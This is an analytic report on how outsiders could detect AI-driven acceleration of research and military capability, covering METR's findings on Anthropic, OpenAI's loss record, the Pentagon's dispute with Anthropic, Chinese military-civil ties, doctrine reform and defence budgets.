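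METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. If the pace doubled, AI would account for about 0.8 of the added 1.0, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. Under the bottleneck formula, AI could produce that speed-up by doing half of the work ten times faster or by making all of the work 1.8 times faster. In the first case, the overall speed-up could not exceed 2 times unless AI took on more tasks, a limit that does not apply in the second. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, highlights METR's finding that no bottleneck has yet appeared.

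Anthropic's acceleration might have come not from automation but from a change in training methods that OpenAI had made a year earlier. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) that OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. AI agents were then too weak to have caused this. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* gives the explanation some support, since three of its four measures sped up at around the time reasoning models appeared. METR itself thinks that causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. METR had interviews and internal data that nostalgebraist did not, but outsiders cannot check most of this evidence because Anthropic redacted the majority of what METR found most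 informative.

### OpenAI's loss record

In November 2026 OpenAI published a record of its models' pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the record for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast.

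This does not mean that research became seven times as fast. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and released the accumulated progress all at once, with much more compute. As a rough test, the faster decline had lasted about nine months by November and had lowered the loss by about 0.12. Two years of delayed progress at the old rate would account for only 0.044 of that. But the old rate includes the years in which pretraining was stuck, so it probably understates what two good years of human research would yield, and the extra compute would explain some of the rest. The record is evidence of acceleration, but fairly weak evidence that AI caused it.

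Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports concerns about the measurement, including that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens and that the test sample was small. He doubts that this explains the shape of the curve. Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index.

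The two kinds of measure also diverge in 2026, when the loss record breaks from its trend but the broader capability indices do not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a hypothesis METR offered on 5 December, that models differ in how well they use long answers, so better prediction need not bring a matching rise in scores. An analyst should therefore track loss and capability separately. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) has since published Anthropic's loss curve, which gives outsiders a second company to follow.

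### Discoveries and forecasts

If AI is speeding up research, discoveries should come faster. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (Cunningham and Rush, 2026) looked for this in public records, using January 2026 as a possible turning point. AI agents collected the data, and the researchers audited it.

Disclosures of software flaws have risen sharply. Developers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 6 flaws in all of 2025 and 39 in 2026 by 5 August. AI had found at least 18 of those 39. The security firm Vulncheck counted 45 percent more flaws in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10 percent more flaws that attackers were known to have used. Attackers can start using a flaw months or years after it is discovered, so the gap may close.

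Mathematics probably sped up too, but the gain is harder to measure. Monthly submissions of combinatorics papers to a leading preprint server roughly doubled between January and July 2026, though more papers don't necessarily mean more discoveries. By August, AI had helped solve three problems that year from well-known lists of open questions, which Cunningham and Rush regard as weak evidence of acceleration.

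The most important result here is for optimisation, where Cunningham and Rush saw no clear change in any of seven series. One of these, the nanoGPT speedrun, is a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible on fixed hardware, so it resembles AI research on a small scale. AI had made five of the record-setting improvements, but they accounted for a fairly small share of the total progress. This is evidence against a large speed-up in August, at least outside the AI companies. It is weaker evidence about research inside them, since a company that finds a better training method has good reason to keep it secret.

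Mowshowitz reports that METR's assessment of Anthropic led many people to expect faster progress. He adds that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, perhaps less than a year away. Forecasts based on the assessment should not count as separate evidence on a watch list.

Progress on WeirdML V2, one of Epoch AI's four capability measures, shows no sign of acceleration. The test gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused their recent training on such conditions. If so, the faster progress on the other measures depends partly on what developers choose to train for, and may not carry over to every part of research.

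### What a foreign service could observe

Companies often use their strongest models internally before releasing them, so tests on public models lag behind what the companies already have. Developers may also weaken the public version. Anthropic has said that Fable 5 limits its help with developing frontier language models, so outsiders who test it on those tasks will underestimate the capabilities available to the company's own researchers.

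Even honest disclosures can leave out a lot. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of a report that Anthropic produced in August. In the public version, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at "not yet" a factor of 2. In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2, and it thought the true figure was plausibly higher. METR read both versions and concludes in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that models from July had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

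Toner and colleagues suggest that the United States and its allies consider collecting intelligence on automation in foreign companies. An American intelligence service could not expect to conduct interviews inside a Chinese laboratory, but it could start with the laboratory's released models. When a developer publishes a model's design, an analyst can estimate the training compute and compare it with the model's scores. If each new model matched its predecessor's scores with a quarter of the compute, and the interval between models fell from a year to four months, the laboratory's methods would appear to be improving much faster than before. The gains could also come from training on a stronger American model's answers, so the analyst would need to look for traces of copying.

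A developer might stop releasing models while its data centres stay busy because it is working for the army, because it is keeping its best model for its own research, or because a training run failed.

Market indicators are easier to collect. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, looks at revenue and the price of compute. That price should rise if better algorithms increase the value of each chip faster than factories can add chips. But it reflects the whole market, so it cannot be used to identify the laboratory responsible, and export controls or a memory shortage would also raise it.

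The most useful secrets are probably simple enough for a single employee to describe to a foreign intelligence service. One example is the list that Chan and colleagues propose companies keep of what AI systems may do with and without human approval, such as changing important code or starting a training run. If a Chinese laboratory began to let AI systems launch its largest training runs without a person's consent, that would be much stronger evidence of automation than another benchmark record, although the service would need to check that staff follow the written rules.

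## Reading the ties between AI developers and the state

A country's armed forces gain nothing from a company's better models until they can use them. The United States has most of the leading developers, but its officials have not always had access to their best models. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the security agencies 120 days to change their purchasing so that their staff could use models as good as those available to the public. Three months later, Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reported an official's complaint that 20 minutes' work with Anthropic's Claude at home took four hours on government systems. This is one person's estimate, but the official gave specific reasons, such as being unable to build agents on the Pentagon's platform.

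Slow access can cancel a lead in research. If a country's access lag is the time between a model's public release and its first use by the armed forces, then

effective lead = laboratories' lead + rival's access lag − own access lag.

Suppose American laboratories are four months ahead of Chinese ones, American forces get each model six months after its public release, and Chinese forces get theirs after two. The American military's effective lead is then 4 + 2 − 6 = 0 months. The lag between release and military access is negative if a state gets models before the public does. Analysts can estimate this lag from release dates and officials' statements about which models are on their networks, although a model on a network may still have few users.

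### A ladder of access

The signs below run from weak to strong evidence that a state is mobilising its AI industry for military use.

| Sign | How an outsider would see it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary contracts | Award notices and company announcements | Governments buy software as any large organisation does |
| Models on classified networks | Security authorisations, officials' remarks, suppliers' job advertisements | People who handle secrets also need to summarise documents |
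| Cleared staff and guarded sites | Jobs that require a security clearance, new fences and guards | The company fears theft by spies or competitors |
| Early or exclusive government access | Testing agreements, or leaks about a model that nobody can buy | Officials are checking the model for dangers before release |
| Releases withheld at government request | A published order, or a launch limited to approved customers | The model could help criminals |
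| State direction of compute | Emergency orders, or customers who suddenly lose capacity | A power shortage or a natural disaster |
| Outright control | Compulsory orders, state-appointed managers, nationalisation | The state is rescuing a bankrupt firm |

Some invented figures show how much the strength of the evidence can vary. If 95 percent of mobilising states and 90 percent of other states had ordinary contracts with AI companies, the likelihood ratio would be about 1.06, and seeing a contract would raise a 5 percent probability of mobilisation only to about 5.3 percent. If 40 percent of mobilising states but only 2 percent of others took charge of private compute, the ratio would be 20, and seeing a state do so would raise the same 5 percent probability to about 51 percent.

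A state can skip some of these steps or take them with only some companies, so analysts should keep a separate record for each developer and each agency. A single national score would have been of little use for the United States in 2026, when one part of the government was removing a company's models while another was testing its most powerful one.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Claude was the first commercial language model that the American government authorised for classified networks, according to Freedberg (2026) in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*. Anthropic also had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *Pentagon clashes with Anthropic over military AI use sources say*. The company therefore already had close ties to the government when the two fell out over who could decide what Claude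 could be used for.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), citing a court opinion, reports that in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reports that the Pentagon was pressing four leading laboratories to accept similar terms.

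On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until 27 February to agree. The Pentagon also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence (Grantham-Philips, Associated Press, 2026, *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*). Anthropic refused on 26 February.

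On 27 February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply chain risk, according to another Associated Press report, O'Brien and Toropin (2026), *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic technology*. Hegseth made a formal determination on 3 March. On 6 March, the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

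Trump's memorandum of 5 June turned the Pentagon's position into general policy. He told agencies to use contract clauses or other means to prevent companies from disabling or restricting any AI system that American forces depend on. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, though they can grant exceptions for up to a year. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who founded the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, told Freedberg that the memorandum undoubtedly came from the Anthropic dispute.

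The same month, the government placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 over concerns about their cybersecurity safeguards. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the order barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from the models. Mitchell (2026) adds in *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access* that it forced the company to suspend both models for everyone. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 first to a group of American organisations that had separate government approval. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after two to three weeks. It had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

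In mid-July, the Air Force sent several of the largest defence contractors a letter telling them to remove Anthropic's products from software used in weapons and control systems by 1 September. About a month later, the same contractors learned that they did not have to do so immediately, although the guidance could change again with the litigation. ChinaTechNews' *US AI arms race* (2026) attributes this account to the New York Times. TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026) provides separate evidence for the order, citing an internal memo, obtained by the trade publication Breaking Defense, in which the Air Force Research Laboratory set the same deadline. The reversal rests on the New York Times alone, so it warrants less confidence than the order.

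The courts have disagreed about Hegseth's blacklisting of Anthropic, for which he used two laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin struck down the designation under one of them as unlawful retaliation, but she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, as Popular AI (2026) explains in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*. On 25 September an appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to do so.

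### Strength or weakness

The Pentagon managed to replace a supplier it had relied on heavily. Emil Michael, its head of research and engineering, said that about 90 percent of classified work had moved to other companies by 10 September. He told reporters that users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. He had good reason to make the change sound successful, but the speed of the move suggests that the Pentagon benefits from having several strong developers to choose from. Michael also conceded that relying on one model had been a mistake.

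But the government had asked for Claude without Anthropic's conditions and did not get it. It never carried out its threat to use the Defense Production Act, and it could not do entirely without the company. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and cyber operations, went on testing Mythos to find weaknesses in American military networks and ways into those of China and other rivals. ChinaTechNews reports that one recently departed official compared giving up Mythos to "unilateral disarmament".

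The dispute therefore shows more state weakness than strength, at least in the kind of power that matters for an approaching shift. The June export controls were a much more impressive use of state power, since they took a company's best models away from all its customers. But both the controls and the blacklisting restricted access to models, and neither gave the military a better one. The Pentagon spent half a year removing a model from its units, whereas a state preparing a breakout would want its strongest models in more of them.

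An analyst in Beijing could reasonably have lowered their estimate of how much American forces would use Claude, but not their estimate for American military AI as a whole by the same amount, because OpenAI and xAI filled much of the gap. The dispute might shorten the access lag if it leaves the Pentagon able to switch quickly to whichever model is best. It could also discourage companies that fear similar treatment from selling to the military at all. In Vincent (2026), *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*, 17 former officials warn that the appeals court's ruling threatens all defence contractors.

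### China's developers

Such an open quarrel would be much less likely in China. Segal describes military-civil fusion as a comprehensive plan, developed over the past decade, to speed technologies with both civilian and military uses to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. The state also has stronger legal powers over companies. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to help with state intelligence work, and Communist Party rules call for a party branch in any firm with at least three party members. The state sometimes buys small stakes in companies too. In 2021, a state-backed company took 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and one of its three board seats.

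These powers are documented, but they are weak indicators. Nearly every large Chinese company has a party branch, so finding one at an AI laboratory is not evidence that the laboratory works for the army. A change would be more informative, for instance if party officials began to approve model releases, or if someone with a military background joined a laboratory's board shortly before it stopped publishing.

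Evidence of travel limits is less firm. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the Chinese authorities had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs not to visit the United States, and The Information reported that some employees of the developer DeepSeek could not travel freely. Both reports relied on unnamed sources. Travel limits sit on the same rung of the ladder as cleared staff and guarded sites, and they have similar innocent explanations. Beijing may want to keep trade secrets in the country, or may fear that its researchers will be detained abroad, as Huawei's finance chief was in Canada in 2018 at the request of the United States.

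The evidence on military use of DeepSeek's models is better. Reuters reviewed Chinese patents, research papers and procurement records in October 2025 and found about a dozen PLA tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek. The state-owned arms maker Norinco had also advertised a military vehicle that used one of DeepSeek's models. This shows that military buyers want the models, but it doesn't show how well the resulting systems work.

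A PLA tender for a DeepSeek model is weak evidence of a tie between the company and the PLA. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so a PLA unit can download and adapt a model without asking the company. Chinese military researchers did this with Llama, a model from the American company Meta, and it wasn't taken as evidence that Meta was working for the PLA. A tender that requires DeepSeek's engineers, or a model the company has never released, would be much stronger evidence.

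American officials have made claims that go beyond the public evidence. In June 2025 a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations. The official pointed to more than 150 mentions of the company in procurement records, but those could all come from buyers who downloaded the model themselves. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported on a White House memo that accused Alibaba of helping the Chinese military target the United States, which Alibaba denied. The officials may have secret evidence for these claims. Until they publish some, an analyst working from open sources should record both as allegations and remember that the US government was arguing for tighter controls on Chinese technology at the time.

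Open models could bring China's access lag close to zero for much of what its companies produce, without any visible contract. Military units would still need chips and people who can make the models useful, and public displays are a poor guide to whether they have them. In Euronews' *‘AI is the key to global power status’* (2026), experts say the true extent of China's military AI remains unclear, despite its shows of autonomous drones and "robot dogs".

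### Mobilisation or ordinary purchasing

Some of what happened in 2026 does look like mobilisation. In his memorandum, Trump set the aim of a "decisive and enduring AI advantage", offered companies help with vetting staff and protecting data centres, and asked for a plan to build secure government computing facilities. The NSA was testing a powerful cyber model against foreign networks. In August the administration talked with OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies about a system for reviewing new models, which could give officials an early look at each one.

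For now, most of the ties between AI developers and the government are better explained as purchasing. Security help is for willing companies, and the computing facilities depend on money from Congress. The government buys from several suppliers and argues with one of them about terms, as a customer would. The June controls were probably about misuse, since the government let Fable 5 return to the public within weeks, which would make little sense if it had wanted to keep the model for its own forces. The NSA's use of Mythos still deserves watching.

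Early access and withheld releases are more informative when they occur together. If officials review a model for a month before it goes on sale, they were probably checking its safety. A military purpose is much more likely if the model is never released to the public and the intelligence services keep using it. Mythos came close to this pattern in June, but private American organisations could use it too, and there are good reasons not to give a hacking tool to everyone. A watch list for the United States might flag any case in which the government asks a developer to keep a model from all private customers and, three months later, the only outside users are military or intelligence agencies.

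That test would often fail in China, where the state could make such a request in private. A better sign there would be a developer known for releasing open models withholding its best one while PLA tenders begin to name the company itself as the supplier. The developer might have withheld the model only to earn more from it, so the analyst should also check whether ordinary customers can still pay to use it.

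## Judging changes in doctrine and organisation

Access to a good model adds little to an army's fighting power if its staff use the model only to summarise documents. To gain more, the army usually has to change its doctrine, units and officers' careers. Such changes leave public traces, but generals can announce them without carrying them out.

### Who gains from a new technology

The political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that the states best able to adopt a military innovation gain the most from it, whether or not they invented it. Adoption depends on what he calls "financial intensity" and "organizational capital", as quoted in a Strategic Studies Quarterly review of his 2010 book. Financial intensity is roughly what the innovation costs, which tends to be less when commercial firms already make most of the parts. Organisational capital is a force's ability to change what it regards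 as its main task, or which officers have the highest standing.

An innovation that is cheap and upsets nobody spreads quickly, so it changes the balance little. An expensive one favours rich states. One that threatens senior officers' careers can hurt the leading power most, because it is the most committed to the old way of fighting. Britain invented the aircraft carrier, but battleship admirals dominated its navy and wanted carriers mainly to launch planes that would spot targets for their guns. The United States and Japan were less committed to battleships and saw that carriers could strike on their own.

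*Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) applies this adoption-capacity theory to AI. Horowitz thinks Project Maven, an American programme that uses AI to analyse drone video, is relatively easy to adopt because it doesn't threaten any high-status job. By contrast, he blames bureaucratic resistance for the US military's failure to fund the X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on an aircraft carrier by itself.

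On this theory, the warning sign is a disruptive use of AI that one side is adopting and the other is resisting. The adopter should be creating new specialities and promoting people who understand both military operations and AI before the balance moves. If both sides are only adding AI to existing jobs, there is little reason to expect a shift. Horowitz also expects a first mover to keep its lead longer if the important military uses of AI come from defence research than if they come from commercial products, which rivals can copy more easily.

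The theory is hard to test because organisational capital is hard to measure. Horowitz concedes that arguments about an organisation's culture can become circular, since nobody may know whether a force can adopt something until it has tried. In his work on terrorist groups, he measured a group's flexibility by its age, but critics writing for H-Diplo/ISSF, an academic forum, argued that size was a better measure. The choice would matter for great powers too, because China's armed forces should count as more flexible than America's by age, since they are younger, but presumably as less flexible by size, since they have more people.

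Stephen Biddle puts more weight on how well a force fights with what it has. Biddle's *Military Power* (2004) dates the last major military innovation to the early twentieth century, when armies facing modern firepower learned to disperse, use cover and coordinate small units with artillery. Later technology has mostly increased the advantage of armies that do this well over those that do it badly. On this view, an observer should see one side's training improve or the other's decay before the military balance shifts. New AI weapons alone should do little against a skilled enemy but could be devastating against one that fails to disperse and hide.

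Andriy Zagorodnyuk, a former Ukrainian defence minister, thinks the change is deeper. In *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* (2026), he argues that drones are making established doctrine unreliable, so forces that keep to it stop being competitive. He too describes a battlefield of small, dispersed units, so the remaining disagreement is over whether the old skills, practised well, are still enough. An analyst should watch training standards most closely if they are, and new units and new doctrine if they aren't.

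### Telling reform from slogans

Official vocabulary can obscure a real change or suggest one that has not happened. *Mosaic warfare* is an American term for fighting with many cheap systems that commanders can combine in different ways, and *Mosaic Warfare In Ukraine* describes how Ukrainian forces follow its main principles without using the name. A general elsewhere could adopt the name without changing any units. The five changes below are better evidence because each requires somebody to give up money, time or standing.

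| Change | Signs of real reform | Signs of a slogan |
|---|---|---|
| New units | They have their own posts, budget and equipment | An existing unit gets a new name |
| Promotion and training | Drone or software officers reach senior command, and AI courses count towards promotion | Officers attend a one-day seminar |
| Delegated authority | Written rules let junior officers, or machines, act without asking | Leaders praise initiative while headquarters still approves every strike |
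| Cancelled programmes | An older weapon loses its funding to pay for the new one | The new programme is an addition to everything else |
| Rewritten manuals | A new edition corrects what failed in an exercise | The manual appears before anyone has tried the idea |

Cancelled programmes and changed promotions deserve the most weight, because the people who lose out from them had good reason to resist. A sensible rule is to call a reform real when at least three of the five changes are present and one of them is a cancellation or a change in who reaches senior command. Britain's navy between the world wars had carriers and trained aircrews, but it would have failed this test while battleship admirals still held the top posts.

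Even after a military reforms, good models can go unused. *From Data to Victory* (Grossman and Goldman, 2026) observes that separate parts of a military organisation typically run the computers, build the models and put the models into operation, and that these three parts are likely to work in isolation. It also argues that having the newest model matters less than having one that is good enough and connected to a working system. An analyst should therefore look for a single commander or joint team with authority over all three parts.

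### The choices AI would reward

An army can also reform in the wrong direction. The RAND report *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026) asks whether AI will favour large forces or sophisticated ones, the side that hides or the side that searches, tight central control or local initiative, and attackers or defenders in cyberspace. It advises the US military to use AI in ways that exploit mass, deception, mission command and cyber resilience.

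The case for mass rests partly on arithmetic. In an example from ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, an account of the RAND report, 950 cheap drones meet 300 autonomous fighters that are nine times as lethal. Under Lanchester's square law, a model of attrition from the First World War, a force's strength is its quality multiplied by the square of its numbers:

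fighters: 9 × 300<sup>2</sup> = 810,000

drones: 1 × 950<sup>2</sup> = 902,500

The 950 drones beat the 300 fighters, with about √(902,500 − 810,000) ≈ 304 drones left. They would also cost less in total if each cost under 32 percent as much as a fighter (300 ÷ 950). In RAND's comparison, a robotic aircraft costs about 21 percent as much as a crewed Chinese J-20 fighter. However, the law assumes that every aircraft can join the fight, which is doubtful for short-range drones in the western Pacific. If that assumption holds, AI would give an advantage to a force whose commanders can lose machines without damaging their careers.

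RAND expects AI to help forces that are hiding more than forces trying to find them. Software could direct decoys, generate false radio traffic and time troop movements for gaps in satellite coverage. The searching side has to merge data from many sensors, and no known method is always fast enough. An army that acted on this expectation would set up a permanent deception staff instead of relying on talented amateurs, as armies often have.

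RAND expects mission command, in which senior leaders set the aim and local units decide how to achieve it, to survive AI. Better software at headquarters doesn't remove the need for local decisions, because units at the front know things that headquarters does not. In cyber operations, AI could favour defenders by writing code with fewer flaws, although the AI systems would also become targets. If AI does favour defenders in this way, a military that replaces its old software would gain more than one that only adds monitoring.

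These conclusions are preliminary and come largely from models and historical cases, so they are more useful for deciding what to look for than for predicting who will win.

### What Chinese officers write

China's military uses the term "intelligentization" for building AI into its weapons, command and logistics. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), another RAND study, reviewed more than 100 articles published in 16 journals between January 2024 and July 2025, along with news reports and officers' statements.

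Most of the research is about the kill chain, the steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. Authors study how AI could recognise targets, combine information from land, sea, air and space, coordinate swarms of drones, and keep data moving between them. Two writers from an air defence brigade in the Eastern Theater Command, which faces Taiwan, propose a system similar to a delivery app. Commanders would post a live list of targets, and software would assign each one to a suitable weapon.

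Logistics is the other main subject. Units in several regions report using AI to manage warehouses, and researchers want it to predict when equipment will fail. For speeding up combat decisions or coordinating swarms, however, Wang and colleagues found only concepts. This contrast between use and concepts is more informative than the number of articles. A later television report, from January 2026, said that researchers at China's National University of Defense Technology had tested a system in which one operator controls more than 200 drones, which is progress by a laboratory rather than a combat unit.

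The authors also admit that they lack realistic data, especially from underwater and from complex air combat, and they think many officers understand AI poorly. They worry about backdoors, about enemies who feed false signals to their systems, and about "information cocoons", in which commanders consider only the options that the software presents.

The PLA's older complaint about the "five incapables" may matter more. The phrase describes officers who struggle to judge a situation, understand their superiors' intent, make their own operational decisions, deploy forces or handle surprises. Mission command depends on these skills. Wang and colleagues suggest watching whether China uses advanced AI to make up for weak commanders. One sign would be rules that let software choose and fire a weapon while a captain still needs permission to do so.

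The study has limits, most of which Wang and colleagues state. They could read only abstracts or summaries of some articles, and they built their list of journals by following leads, so they may have missed relevant work. They could not tell which articles had influenced anyone. They also found little about escalation or loss of control over AI, but Chinese officers may discuss these subjects in classified journals.

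The most important question Wang and colleagues leave open is whether the journals predict what the PLA will field. An analyst could test this by collecting the proposals published in the same journals in, say, 2016 and counting how many had reached units ten years later. Without such a count, a surge of articles on swarms should change an analyst's estimate only slightly.

### China's reorganisation

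China's changes to its command structure are stronger evidence. In April 2024 China dissolved its Strategic Support Force, which it had created at the end of 2015 to bring together space, cyber and electronic warfare. In the same restructuring it founded the Information Support Force, which Xi Jinping described as a key pillar in planning, building and running the military's network information system.

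In June 2025, the new force gained its own engineering university, formerly a college of the National University of Defense Technology. China raised the university's rank by one grade and gave it ten degree subjects, including big data and data links.

These steps count as a new unit and a change in training, so on this evidence China meets two of the five conditions. The reform fits the journals' concern with communications, since swarms and shared target lists need reliable networks. But China may also have made it because the Strategic Support Force had not worked, in which case China was repairing a weakness and not necessarily pulling ahead.

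### American orders and Ukraine's drone branch

The American changes of 2026 began with orders from senior leaders. In his January military AI strategy, Hegseth named seven priority projects, put one leader in charge of each, and told the department to get new models to users within 30 days of public release. Trump's June memorandum added a deadline for purchasing. Deadlines help outside observers, who can check whether officials meet them. The official's complaint in September about slow government systems suggests that access was still poor in at least one office.

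Both orders deal mainly with tools and purchasing, and would count as reform under the test only if they led to changes in headquarters, careers or weapons programmes. Some American specialists want such changes. CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* proposes replacing a staff system that dates from Napoleon with smaller teams supported by AI. US Army War College Press' *Fighting with Data* (2026) argues that AI-enabled command moves much of the thinking from staffs to machines. If the army acted on these ideas, a typical division headquarters should have fewer posts.

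American AI purchasing may also work against mission command. An article on the defence website War on the Rocks warns that the Pentagon's reliance on closed frontier models encourages centralisation. A unit that can reach a model only through a distant data centre loses access when the enemy cuts the link, so contracts for models that run on a unit's own computers would be an encouraging sign for mission command.

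Ukraine has gone further. In 2024 it made its Unmanned Systems Forces a separate branch. Robert Brovdi, a former businessman who rose by leading a drone unit, has commanded them since June 2025. Zagorodnyuk adds that combat formations do their own research and work directly with manufacturers, which is a substantial delegation of authority. These changes in structure, promotion and authority are enough to pass the test.

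Zagorodnyuk reports that drone units make up 20 percent of Ukraine's personnel and inflict more than 80 percent of enemy casualties. Drone units therefore inflict at least 16 times as many casualties per person as the rest of the force ((80 ÷ 20) ÷ (20 ÷ 80) = 16). The ratio exaggerates what Ukraine would gain by moving more infantry into drone units, because other troops hold the ground and supply the drone crews.

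Russia's approach is more centralised, with the state directing development and production, and Zagorodnyuk considers Russia ahead in some areas. It has been especially active with drones controlled through fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming can't affect. An analyst should not rate China lower simply because its reforms look more like Russia's than Ukraine's.

### When doctrine follows combat

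If armies change their doctrine only after battle exposes its faults, the changes come too late to give warning. E-International Relations' *Technology and Military Diffusion* lists operational challenges among the main drivers of wartime innovation, and Ukraine created its drone branch after two years of full-scale war. The US Army War College's *Constraint Breeds Lethality* gives the example of the Lancet attack drone, which Russia developed under sanctions with smuggled Nvidia modules. By mid-2024, Russia claimed that the Lancet hit 77.7 percent of its targets. The paper raises the question of whether American leaders will reform deliberately or wait until setbacks force them to.

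The objection is largely right about armies already at war, but armies have sometimes changed in peacetime. In the mid-nineteenth century every European country had railways, rifles and the telegraph, and Prussia was the first to work out how to combine them. In 1940 Germany, Britain and France all had tanks, trucks, radios and aircraft, but Germany had a new concept for using them together. It had used much of that concept in Poland eight months earlier, which gave the French some warning but not enough time to rebuild their army.

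China last fought a major war in 1979. Any reform it makes before a war over Taiwan will have to be based on exercises, theory and other countries' wars, so its new units and manuals could appear before its forces' actual capability changes. They would be much stronger evidence of what China is preparing to do than of whether its units could do it.

Armies can also learn the wrong lessons from other countries' wars. A second article on War on the Rocks cautions NATO against adopting Ukraine's lessons wholesale, and the same caution applies to China. A Chinese branch built around short-range FPV drones could pass every part of the test and still contribute little to a landing on Taiwan, for the reason Culver gives. An analyst should therefore record which war each reform would be useful in. A new brigade that trains to launch drones across 130 kilometres of sea would be much stronger evidence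 of preparation for Taiwan.

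## Reading defence budgets and contracts for AI-based systems

Budgets and contracts can give warning before new weapons reach units. A brigade training to launch drones across the Taiwan Strait, for example, needs drones that its government has to order months or years before they arrive. But budgets and contracts are easy to misread, because money labelled "AI" often pays for other things, and some of the money leaders announce never becomes available.

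### What makes a system AI-native

An AI-native system is one whose function fails without the AI. A drone that has to find a ship by itself after jamming has cut its radio link is AI-native, because it would fly past the target without its recognition software. A fighter aircraft with software that predicts engine faults is an older weapon with AI added, because it would fly and shoot just as well with the software switched off. The classification can depend on the job, since the same drone does not need its AI when a pilot steers it by radio.

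Adding software to an existing force usually makes it somewhat better, while an AI-native weapon may let a force do something new, such as attack with more drones than it has pilots. Chinese official thinking starts from existing weapons. Wang and colleagues describe a sequence that Xi Jinping set out in 2020: the armed forces acquire modern weapons, then digitise the information from them, then use AI to manage that information and automate the weapons. Much Chinese military spending on AI may therefore go towards improving existing ships and aircraft.

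Budget lines rarely separate AI-based systems from others, because officials group spending by office or by broad technology. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) oversees American work on drones and other uncrewed systems. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the group's proposed $53.6 billion was for "all unmanned efforts", including training and maintenance. That total therefore includes the full cost of drones that soldiers steer by hand. DefenseScoop (2026) reports more than $70 billion for the same year, which also includes weapons for shooting drones down. Neither total shows how much would go to systems that depend on AI.

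### From request to fielding

American defence money passes through five stages. The president sends Congress a request, and Congress appropriates money, which gives the Pentagon legal permission to spend it. (A separate authorisation act sets policy and recommends amounts but provides no money.) The Pentagon then signs contracts, and manufacturers deliver the goods. The last stage is fielding, which is complete only when a unit has the crews, spare parts and ammunition to use the system.

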